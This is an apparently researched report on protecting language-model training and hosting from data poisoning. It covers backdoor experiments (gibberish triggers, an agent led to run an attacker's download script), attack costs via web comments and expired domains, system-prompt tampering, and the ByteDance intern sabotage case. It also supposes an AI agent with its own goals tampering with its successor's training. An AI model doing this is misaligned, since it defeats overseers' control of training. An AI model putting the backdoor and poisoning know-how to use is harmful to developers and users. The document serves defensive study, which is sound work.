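# Defending language models against data poisoning by securing the servers and pipelines that train and host them

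## How training data is poisoned and which defences act on the infrastructure

A large language model learns by predicting text, first from an enormous general collection and then from smaller sets of examples that show how an assistant should behave. Its behaviour comes from this text rather than from written rules, so anyone who can change the text can change how the model behaves. Data poisoning is the adding or altering of training data to make the trained model behave as someone other than its developer wants. For example, a marketing firm might post thousands of web comments that praise one make of car over its rival, hoping that a future model will pick up the preference.

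Infrastructure controls protect the machines, accounts, storage and software through which the training text and the model pass, while other defences look for poison in the text itself or test the model afterwards. These controls come from ordinary computer security, which has three aims. Confidentiality means keeping secrets, availability means keeping the system running, and integrity means that nobody has changed data, software or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authority. In the policy study *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that integrity has had the least attention of the three. Outages cost companies money, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework against the theft of weights, but integrity has no equivalent.

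Attacks on integrity can be divided into two kinds by what the attacker wants. Model sabotage makes a model less capable or less efficient. For example, a rival state might poison a coding model so that it writes worse code for everybody. Model subversion makes a model serve the attacker. A subverted coding assistant might write sound code for most customers but insert exploitable bugs into software for the US government. That assistant would have a backdoor, which is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger.

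At least one backdoor in a commercial model seems to have been accidental. Banerjee describes in a blog post how xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from the social network X, which included many prompts by the pseudonymous researcher Pliny the Liberator for bypassing safety rules. Typing "!Pliny" was then enough to remove the model's guardrails. Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny planned this.

Subversion can also work without a trigger. A steady political bias is fairly easy to find because it appears whenever testers ask about politics. A secret loyalty, in which the model schemes for the attacker in many kinds of situations, would be much harder to find, and Banerjee and Aarne consider it the most serious long-term threat. Sabotage usually shows up in benchmark scores, though Banerjee notes that an attack could harm real work without changing those scores.

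### From the web page to the training set

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) describes where the training data for its model Claude Opus 5 comes from. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), datasets from the sharing platforms GitHub and Hugging Face, pages from the company's own crawler, private datasets from third parties, chats from users who allow it, and synthetic text from other models. The text alone comes to more than 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Anyone who can publish on a page that a crawler visits can add text to this raw data without any access to the company.

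Most text that outsiders plant on web pages never reaches the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much does, using stored copies of web pages to avoid spamming real sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. When they replaced existing comments with their own text, the software that turns a web page into plain text kept 71.9% of the replacements. The pages then went through three filters. Simple rules on length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, a language check passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Multiplying these rates gives an attempted comment about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set.

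That figure is based on the assumption that the attacker can post on every page with comments, so logins and moderators would lower it. Even so, if a backdoor needs only a few hundred documents, the attacker has to try roughly 100,000 to a million pages, which automated commenting can manage. Site owners decide who may post, crawl operators decide what to capture, and developers set the filters, so the attacker controls none of these stages directly. The route also matters, since Graf and colleagues found that poison in automated web advertisements would fail because the advertisement's content never appears in the extracted text.

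Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and their users download the content later. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with American and allied partner agencies, describes how an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and put new content there, for as little as $60 for one image dataset. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, so an attacker can make malicious edits just before a snapshot, leaving editors no time to undo them.

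A simple infrastructure control against the expired domains is for the curator to publish a hash beside each address. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes, so the downloader can discard any file that no longer matches. Hashes do not help with an ordinary web crawl, because no trusted earlier version exists to compare against, and a page that was already poisoned when the crawler first saw it gets a valid hash.

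Filtering is the first step at which inside access helps an attacker. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) mentions filtering data for quality and safety and removing duplicates before training. An employee who can edit such filters can let poison through without altering any documents, and one who can only read them can tell an accomplice how to write poison that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want two people to approve any change to a filter, and they want developers to occasionally insert known poison to check whether the filter still catches it.

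Even an untampered filter makes mistakes, and at this scale small error rates matter. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical corpus of 100 trillion tokens. If about 287,000 poisoned tokens are enough to create a backdoor, an attacker facing a filter that removes 99.9% of the poison must supply about 287 million, which is a thousand times as many but still only 0.00029% of the corpus.

### Inside the developer's systems

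The filtered batch sits in storage until training begins, and anyone with write access can change it, including an intruder with an engineer's password. The oldest remedy is least privilege, giving each person and program only the access the job requires. The NSA guidance adds digital signatures. The person who approves a file uses a secret key to compute a signature from it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The agencies recommend a signed database where users can add entries but cannot overwrite old ones. The developer should check the database's certificate before every training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the data.

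Pre-training comes next, the long stage in which the model learns from the general collection. Here, people who control the training code can also alter the training procedure and leave the data alone. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this model poisoning to distinguish it from data poisoning. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in training, and record the model's prediction error at each. Crude tampering with the weights shows up in that record as a sudden jump in error, though Banerjee suspects that companies in a hurry may not check it. Hashes are of limited use during training because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed reference to check them against.

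*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) provides clearer evidence of what an outsider's poison can do once it gets this far. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. Much of the poison looked like dull technical writing, such as notes on software changes, and stated that a certain trigger calls for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. The researchers then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer.

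The backdoor survived, and in one version its trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on a target's machine without the attacker putting it there. On 92.7% of requests with this trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a string of odd characters, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples, and ordinary capability tests did not reveal a problem.

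Banerjee had counted later training as a chance to wash out early poison, and Graf and colleagues found that it partly did. After clean instruction training, their model of 65 million parameters kept about 40% of a planted brand preference, and their model of 709 million kept under 15%. Larger size therefore helped in this experiment, though it hurt in the other. The two experiments planted different things (a mild preference and an explicit rule) and measured them differently, so the results don't flatly contradict each other, but a developer could hardly rely on clean later training to remove poison. The evidence for the attack also has limits, because Hu and colleagues mixed their poison directly into a prepared corpus and did not test whether it would get past the filters. A share of 0.1% is also a lot of text, equal to 10 billion tokens in a corpus of 10 trillion, although they still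 measured some success at one part in 200,000.

Post-training, the stage that turns the raw model into an assistant, uses smaller and mostly private sets of example answers and human ratings. Poisoning these sets usually requires an insider (a person or an AI agent with legitimate access) or an intruder who has gained the same access, but there are exceptions. Anthropic may train on chats that users submit through its feedback buttons, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that attackers could coax a model into giving slanted answers and then reward them with a thumbs up. OpenAI lists data that vendors create, so a vendor's staff can also influence it.

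Attackers with inside access can poison data more effectively because they can study the filters first. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to identify the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the poisoning worked. If inspection can fail this badly, defenders have to rely more on controlling who can write to the post-training data.

### Swapped weights and altered instructions

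When training ends, the developer copies the final checkpoint to the servers that answer users. Two kinds of tampering at this point can look like data poisoning to an outside observer, even if the training data is clean.

In a model swap, an attacker with access to the servers replaces the approved weights with a poisoned model trained elsewhere. Checks on the training data cannot detect this. Hashes are of limited use during training, but they work well here because finished weights do not change. The operator can regularly hash the weights on the server and compare the result with the hash of the signed checkpoint.

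The system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before each conversation, is a still easier target because changing it requires no training. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Newsday (2025) reported xAI's explanation that an employee had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the change was to the prompt, and xAI promised safeguards to prevent employees from making such changes without review. An operator can undo a bad prompt by restoring the old text, without retraining the model. An attacker can combine the two methods, because an altered prompt can supply the trigger for a backdoor already in the weights.

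### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers because they have the money, the skills and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. States can also try to poison training data from outside a developer's systems. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 Russian websites, has published millions of articles. Banerjee found no good evidence that this material had reached training sets. However, *AI Poisoning* (2026), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports an audit that found Pravda content in Common Crawl, along with further signs that models had ingested it. Content in the crawl must still pass the filtering described above before it reaches a training set.

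Insiders range from junior engineers who handle the data to executives who can override the security rules. The activist campaign Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, tries to feed AI companies' crawlers text that will sabotage their models. Futurism relays a claim that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies, which would make some of them potential insiders. An AI agent could also be an attacker, since developers already use models to write their code, and a model with goals of its own could tamper with the training of its successor. Banerjee and Aarne add terrorist groups, probably limited to crude poisoning of public data, and leave out ordinary criminals because, they argue, ransomware pays better.

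### Four families of defence

The defences fall into four families, which act at different steps.

| Family | Where it acts | Typical measures | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security | Storage, filter code, training systems, checkpoints, servers | Least privilege, signatures, hashes, intrusion detection | Poison already in public text when the developer collects it |
| Data auditing | Collection and filtering, before training | Content filters, records of where data came from | Poison that looks harmless |
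| Examination of the model | Checkpoints and the finished model | Test prompts, analysis of the weights | Backdoors whose trigger nobody tries |
| Restoration | After someone finds the poison | Unlearning, retraining, return to an earlier checkpoint | Poison that nobody has found |

Intrusion detection software watches machines, accounts and network traffic for signs of unauthorised activity and alerts the defenders. Banerjee and Aarne list AI control where the table has restoration. In AI control, the operator assumes that the model may be compromised, limits what it can do and monitors it in use. Other papers discuss restoration. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) covers methods that force a finished model back to benign behaviour, and Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*,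 want operators to have a written plan for rolling a model back when they discover poisoning.

As the table shows, infrastructure security is weakest as prevention at the public web page, where poisoning is easiest. But the other families of defence depend on it. Returning to an earlier checkpoint is safe only if nobody has tampered with that checkpoint, and tracing a bad behaviour to its source requires a trustworthy record of what the model learned from. Banerjee also suggests that a developer who could be sure the stored training data was the data the model saw could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which might expose both a backdoor and its trigger. That would take a great deal of computing, and the developer might need to know roughly what misbehaviour to look for.

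## Poisoned public web pages: the 250-document experiment

Until late 2025, researchers usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. They might test, for example, what an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the text could do. By this measure, large models look fairly safe. Developers train larger models on more text, so 0.1% grows to billions of tokens, and few attackers could write that much or get it crawled.

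In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) challenged this assumption. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while they increased the size of the model and its training data. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a simple backdoor into every size of model they trained.

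### How the experiment worked

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a training budget well, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

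The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger `<SUDO>`. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the model's vocabulary. An attacker could put such a trigger on a website to make models fail when they read it, but this is mild compared with a backdoor that leaks data or writes insecure code. Anthropic says it chose gibberish because researchers can measure it easily and on the raw model, whereas a backdoor for insecure code shows up reliably only after further training on coding.

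The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was then noticeably degraded.

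### A number instead of a percentage

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked on the largest model even though the poisoned share of its data was more than twenty times smaller.

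The timing of the backdoor also suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the backdoor began to appear after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the total was 250 or 500, which may be why 100 documents were not enough. With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor more slowly than the others. Souly and colleagues suggest that a larger model sees more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but also learns more from each example, and that these two effects offset each other.

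They then tested a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter version from halfway through training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples predicted the attack's success better than their share of the data. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples it processes before each weight update. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn a backdoor.

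The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

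Some later results fit this pattern. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that makes a fine-tuned model reveal its private training examples. With 100 poisoned samples, the model reproduced between about 6% and 7.5% of the examples almost word for word, and the rate barely changed as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. Because the dataset grew only fourfold, this is a weaker test than the original experiment.

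The brand-preference experiment by Graf and colleagues gives a rougher check, because they set the poison as a share of the data. Their models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the shares can be converted into amounts. About 260,000 poisoned tokens shifted the raw 65-million-parameter model's preference by 9.5 percentage points. About 280,000 shifted the 709-million-parameter model's by 11.1 points, even though it trained on eleven times as much text. Other pairs match less well. For example, 600,000 tokens moved a 150-million-parameter model by 16 points, while 520,000 moved a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2. Even so, the effect follows the amount of poison more closely than its percentage of the data.

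### Larger models and worse behaviours

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models. It is also unclear whether more harmful behaviours need the same number of poisoned documents. Earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that produce bad code or bypass safety rules than ones that produce gibberish.

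Souly and colleagues also did not demonstrate a working attack on a finished assistant. In their tests, backdoors from pre-training did not survive post-training, though they note that they used fairly small models and a simpler procedure than a real developer would. Further pre-training on clean data also slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

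The malicious-command experiment by Hu and colleagues is closer to a realistic attack because the backdoor survived post-training, but it needed far more poison to work well. With the odd-character trigger and the smallest dose, 2,500 poisoned documents (about 500,000 tokens), their finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. The rate was 0.8% at an intermediate dose and 20% at 200 times the smallest dose. The researchers attributed the dip at the intermediate dose to noise, because they trained only one model at each of these doses.

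So this attack would probably have needed more than 250 documents. It is still unknown whether the number needed stays fixed as the amount of clean data grows, because Hu and colleagues trained all their models on 100 billion tokens.

Sabotage without a trigger seems to follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, mixed random poison into training data and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly Cε^a, where ε is the share of poison in the data, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. For a given model, diluting the poison therefore reduces the damage, and the exponent a determines how fast. Halder and colleagues prove that a would generally be 2 under smooth mathematical assumptions, in which case a tenth of the poison would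 do a hundredth of the damage. They measured exponents that were not whole numbers, and suggest that this happens because rare examples carry much of the information in language.

A saboteur who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore still has to add poisoned documents in proportion to the size of the training set, but someone planting a simple backdoor may not have to.

### What a filter does to the attacker's costs

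A fixed dose makes filters difficult to design. If n poisoned tokens must reach the model and the filter removes a fraction r of all poison, the attacker has to plant n/(1 − r) tokens. Banerjee and Aarne use this to calculate that an attacker facing a filter that catches 99.9% of poison would need 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token corpus. They assume a dose of 250 documents of about 1,150 tokens each and a model of 5 trillion parameters, which would need 100 trillion training tokens at 20 per parameter. If the filter catches only 99%, the attacker needs 29 million tokens, or 0.000029% of the corpus.

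Their document length is somewhat low. Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680 tokens, which would raise the first result to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042%. This makes little difference to the argument, but the following assumptions could make a large one:

- The dose stays constant in a model about 385 times as large as any that Souly and colleagues tested, with 385 times as much training data.
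- The filter catches each poisoned document with the same independent probability. In practice, a filter that recognises one document will often recognise its close copies too, and a filter that misses one may miss them all.
- The filter never removes clean text by mistake. If it wrongly discarded 1% of this corpus, the developer would lose a trillion tokens, about 3,500 times the amount of poison.

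Banerjee and Aarne mention the last assumption themselves and conclude that even fairly good filters would make the model less capable.

The tiny percentages also understate how hard the attack is. The 287 million tokens correspond to 250,000 documents, and the attacker has to get all of them to the filter. At the 0.13% survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, the attacker would need about 190,000 attempts for 250 documents to survive. If the developer then added a separate poison filter that caught 99.9% of what remained, the attacker would need about 190 million attempts. Posting that many comments would be much more likely to alert site owners and trigger spam filters.

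The poison in the 250-document experiment would also be unusually easy to remove. Souly and colleagues put it directly into the training data, so it never had to pass a filter. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this destroyed gibberish poison. But about two-thirds of their planted claims about brands survived the rewriting, and data-level defences miss some forms of poison altogether.

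Anthropic argues that publishing the result helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers' main difficulty was already getting any page into a training set, and an attacker who could guarantee one page could make it longer. Defenders can also inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison. The argument about access is weaker now than in 2025, because Graf and colleagues have identified a plausible way to get text into training sets through public comments.

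### Why secure storage preserves the poison

Suppose the developer's crawler copies a poisoned page. The storage system hashes the file, an engineer signs it, and access rules prevent anyone from changing it. Two years later, the hash still matches and the signature is still valid because the file, including the poison, has not changed.

The controls worked as intended, and the engineer who signed the file did not know it contained a backdoor. Stronger access controls also would not have stopped the jailbreak text that reached DeepSeek through public code repositories.

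Secure infrastructure can still make the poison easier to trace. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record the web address and collection time of every document and to log each change they make to it. If someone later discovers that a site was poisoned, the developer can find every other document that came from it. The log has to be tamper-proof, or an intruder could erase the link between a document and its source.

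Graf and colleagues propose using information about a page's origin before training as well. Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can comment without logging in, or remove the comments. They could also compare successive crawls of the same page and treat new comments as riskier. Comparing whole pages would be less useful, because legitimate pages change all the time and by any amount. The researchers have not tested these proposals.

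### Pages that change after someone lists them

Hashes do work against the expired-domain attack, because the page was clean when a trusted person first looked at it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues named this kind of attack split-view poisoning, because the person who compiles a dataset and the person who later downloads it see different content at the same address.

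"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" studied ten image datasets that list each image's web address with a caption or name. Maintainers often avoid distributing the images themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. In 2022, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought expired domains that hosted between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were generally easier to poison because more of their domains had expired.

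Carlini and colleagues urged dataset maintainers to publish a hash of each image, and the maintainers of six datasets did. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most widely used download tool. Two older face datasets already had published hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each could check them, so most people who used those scripts got no protection from the hashes.

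However, checking hashes can also discard harmless images, because a hash shows that a file has changed but not why. If a site owner crops an image, compresses it or replaces it with a sharper copy, the hash changes just as it would if an attacker had swapped the picture. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions, a dataset whose original 2018 images they had. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million images, 62% of those still online, though most of the changes were presumably innocent.

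A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the data. But attackers can make a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues do not consider it a real defence. Developers who use these datasets must choose between losing a lot of good data and accepting files that nobody has verified. They could avoid the problem by keeping their own copy from the start, if they can afford the storage and have the right to keep one.

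For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommend delaying the release of snapshots instead, because attackers can slip in edits just before one is taken. They estimated that a well-timed attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, ignoring limits on how fast one person can edit. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied the corrections trusted moderators made in that time, the share of malicious edits caught would rise from about 50% to 90%. This works because Wikipedia has people who check its pages, and the web as a whole has no such reviewers.

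Both defences also depend on honest maintainers and an untampered list. Anyone who can edit the list can replace both an address and its hash, and the poisoned file will then pass every downloader's check.

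## The ByteDance intern: limiting what insiders can change

Employees can often edit a dataset, its hashes or the code that reads them with the permissions they already need for their work. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused an intern of using such access to disrupt his colleagues' model training. The company's allegation concerns program code and training jobs, so this is not a proven case of data poisoning, although Chinese media often call it "poisoning". An insider could use the same kind of access to poison data, because someone who can alter a training job can often alter its data too.

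### The accusations and the court case

Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University, was an intern on ByteDance's advertising technology team. According to the company, he wrote and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack a research project's training jobs because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its computing resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August and informed his university.

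The story spread in October through rumours on Chinese social media. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* describes posts claiming that the sabotage involved more than 8,000 chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance confirmed the dismissal but called these figures exaggerated and said the intern had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models. The company did not disclose the real cost, according to Yicai's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. The headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024) gave damages of $10 million as a fact, although the article attributes the sum to social media.

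In November ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. An unnamed company source said it sued because he had repeatedly denied any wrongdoing, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*. A court later ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages. Bloomberg saw the judgment, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) relayed its report in *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). ByteDance has appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

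That month Tian gave a fuller account on a podcast. Yang (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, quotes him as saying he had GPT write a program to stop or freeze another intern's jobs, and did this about five times in ten days. Tian said the other intern had been stopping colleagues' programs and the team's leaders had not intervened. He accepts the court's award but rejects the word "poisoning", and says he never touched anyone else's experiments.

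Within a day, five former colleagues put their names to a document describing a much larger campaign. According to *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), from the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), they say that the tampering began in March, three months earlier than ByteDance alleges, and that it first hit LlamaGen, an image-generation project, and then Goku, a video-generation project. ifeng looked into three of the people named and found that two were joint first authors of Goku. This makes the document likely to be genuine but does not show that its claims are true.

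Some of the alleged changes were tiny. In its simplest form, a training step updates a weight θ by the rule θ ← θ − ηg, where g is the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The colleagues say Tian altered the optimiser, the software that applies this rule, so that the model moved towards larger errors, which amounts to changing the minus sign to a plus. They also say he doubled the step size while the logs still showed the normal value, and made the order of the training data depend on the current time so that nobody could repeat a faulty run exactly.

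The claim about LlamaGen comes closest to data poisoning. The project's image model learned from numbers that a separate model, the text encoder, produced from captions. The team kept those numbers on a server that the whole group shared, according to Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026). The colleagues allege that Tian added noise to the encoder's weights, which would have corrupted part of the image model's training data. Tian had not responded to the details when Huxiu published its article on 15 October, and an award for breach of contract does not settle them. He does admit interfering with another intern's jobs.

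### Limiting each person's access

Under least privilege, an intern could start and stop his own jobs, read the group's shared files and write only to his own project's folders. The cluster's job scheduler would reject requests to stop anyone else's jobs. These limits would have blocked the acts Tian admits, as long as he had no administrator account. They would also have blocked the alleged change to the text encoder, because he could have read the shared copy but not overwritten it.

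It is hard to decide what access a job requires. Tian had spent three years in the team, and interns led many of its projects, according to Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026). TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) also notes that companies often give interns critical roles. Such projects could not have worked if every intern had less access than every employee, so permissions have to depend on the project, not the job title. They also have to end with the project, because people who move between projects tend to collect permissions, and a long-serving intern can end up with more access than a new manager.

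An industry insider told Yicai that the affair exposed a lack of "permission isolation" at ByteDance. Isolation means that each group's jobs run in an environment with its own accounts and storage, so that a program in one environment cannot reach another. Isolating whole teams would not have helped, because Tian and the colleagues who accuse him worked in the same team. Isolating each project would have blocked most of the alleged acts against projects he did not belong to. ByteDance might also have had to isolate each person's jobs to block the acts he admits. Full isolation is expensive if every project needs its own copy of large models and datasets, but projects can share a single read-only copy.

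Short-lived credentials would have helped much less. A credential is the password, key or token that proves to a system who is making a request. A short-lived one expires after perhaps an hour, and the user's software then has to ask for another. While Tian was still an intern, the system would have kept renewing his access, so this control would have blocked nothing and at most recorded when he was connected. Short-lived credentials are more useful when a thief has copied a key or an administrator forgets to close the account of someone who has left. Tian says he lost his access soon after the company found him out. If the colleagues are right that he had also left a program on a shared disk that accepted remote commands, closing his account might not have disabled it. Someone would have had to find the program or rebuild the system from a clean copy.

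### Checking changes that people are allowed to make

Permissions cannot stop people from misusing access they need. For code, the usual remedy is to separate the roles of author, reviewer and releaser. One engineer writes a change, another reads and approves it, and a third person, or an automated system that neither engineer controls, builds the approved version and installs it on the cluster. The author therefore cannot put unreviewed code into a shared environment.

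This would have worked only if the reviewers could see the changes. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an anonymous accusation against Tian, claims that he altered the source code of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, inside containers, which are packages that hold a program and all the software it needs. Git, which records changes to a team's code, did not track what was inside them. In that case, ordinary code review would have missed the changes, since nobody would have submitted them. To block them, the cluster would have had to reject any container that the release system had not built and prevent users from editing a container after approval.

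If a reviewer had seen the changes, the reversed sign in the optimiser should have been easy to catch, because honest engineers rarely need to edit that line. The change to the data order would have been harder, because programmers often have innocent reasons to use the current time to produce random numbers. Review would probably have blocked the crude changes but only delayed the subtle ones while the intern looked for a version that seemed harmless.

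Two-person approval applies the same idea to data and other sensitive actions. Anyone who wants to overwrite a dataset or replace a model's weights needs a second person's consent before the system carries out the request. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for changing datasets and for deploying a new model. It would not have protected the jobs that Tian admits stopping, because stopping a job changes neither data nor code.

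For the text encoder, two-person approval would have worked only with a technical check. The encoder was Flan-T5-XXL, a public model with about 11 billion parameters, and nobody can spot noise by looking at that many numbers. But the approver could have compared the file's hash with that of the public original and refused the change if they differed. A private dataset that grows every week has no such original to compare against, so the approver has to rely on samples and the author's explanation, and a tired approver with dozens of requests may stop reading them.

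Even when these controls fail to block an action, they can record which account took it. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes failures such as frozen jobs as common in large-scale training, so deliberate interference could easily pass for a fault. The colleagues say they took shifts for months looking for the cause. A log of who had stopped each job or replaced each file would have narrowed the search, provided the culprit could not edit it, although it would not have proved intent by itself.

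### Insider programmes

According to the anonymous accusation, Tian also attended the meetings where colleagues discussed the faults, and adapted his code to their diagnoses. If so, the meetings helped him avoid detection. An insider programme is meant to prevent this by giving such cases to a small group of security, personnel and legal staff outside the affected team. The same group can vet people before they receive sensitive access and make sure it is removed when they leave. Banerjee and Aarne want AI developers to strengthen these programmes, because insiders already know where the monitoring has gaps.

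A programme can also deal with a grievance before it leads to sabotage. ByteDance and Tian both connect his actions to a dispute over computing resources, and he says that complaining to the team's leader had no effect. If his account of the motive is right, a scheduler that limited each person's computing time might have removed the cause, but Huxiu disputes that account. LlamaGen, the earliest alleged target, used fewer than 100 chips, and nobody was monopolising the cluster at the time. The alleged attacks also wasted computing time instead of freeing it for others.

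Punishing insiders is a poor substitute for preventing sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne expect the threat of prosecution to deter some insiders, but they know of no case that tests whether the main US computer-crime law covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. In China, the first judgment against Tian cost him 500,000 yuan and the wages from his internship. Investors have since put nearly $30 million into his AI company.

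### Contractors and senior staff

Contractors usually need less access than employees, and the developer has less say over who they are. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 policy essay, describes how, in April of that year, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, then on limited release, through access Anthropic had given a contractor. The same essay rates leading AI companies' security as roughly equal to a RAND level that should stop most insiders, so the breach shows that such a rating does not guarantee that every contractor's account is safe.

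That breach involved access to a model, not changes to one, but a contractor with write access to training data could similarly put a model's integrity at risk. A firm that writes example answers for post-training needs only to upload them to its own folder. An employee can then check the batch and copy it into the training set. This prevents the contractor from altering existing data, but a dishonest contractor could still hide poison in the new batch.

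Two-person approval is weaker against senior staff because it assumes that the second person is free to refuse. An engineer who can turn down an intern's request may not turn down the chief executive's. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review it. They especially worry about a period of sudden technical progress, when an executive might be tempted to give a very capable model a secret loyalty.

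They also recommend that developers divide knowledge of the data filters among several teams, so that no single insider understands the whole system. This could make the problem worse because, as they acknowledge, it concentrates power in the few researchers who do know all of it.

Companies can address this by choosing approvers who do not report to the person making the request and by ensuring that no single account can switch off the approval rule. They will still want an override for emergencies, and the system can record each use and notify the board without blocking it. If the executive also controls the board, internal rules offer little protection, and someone outside the company would have to do the checking.

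### What the controls cost

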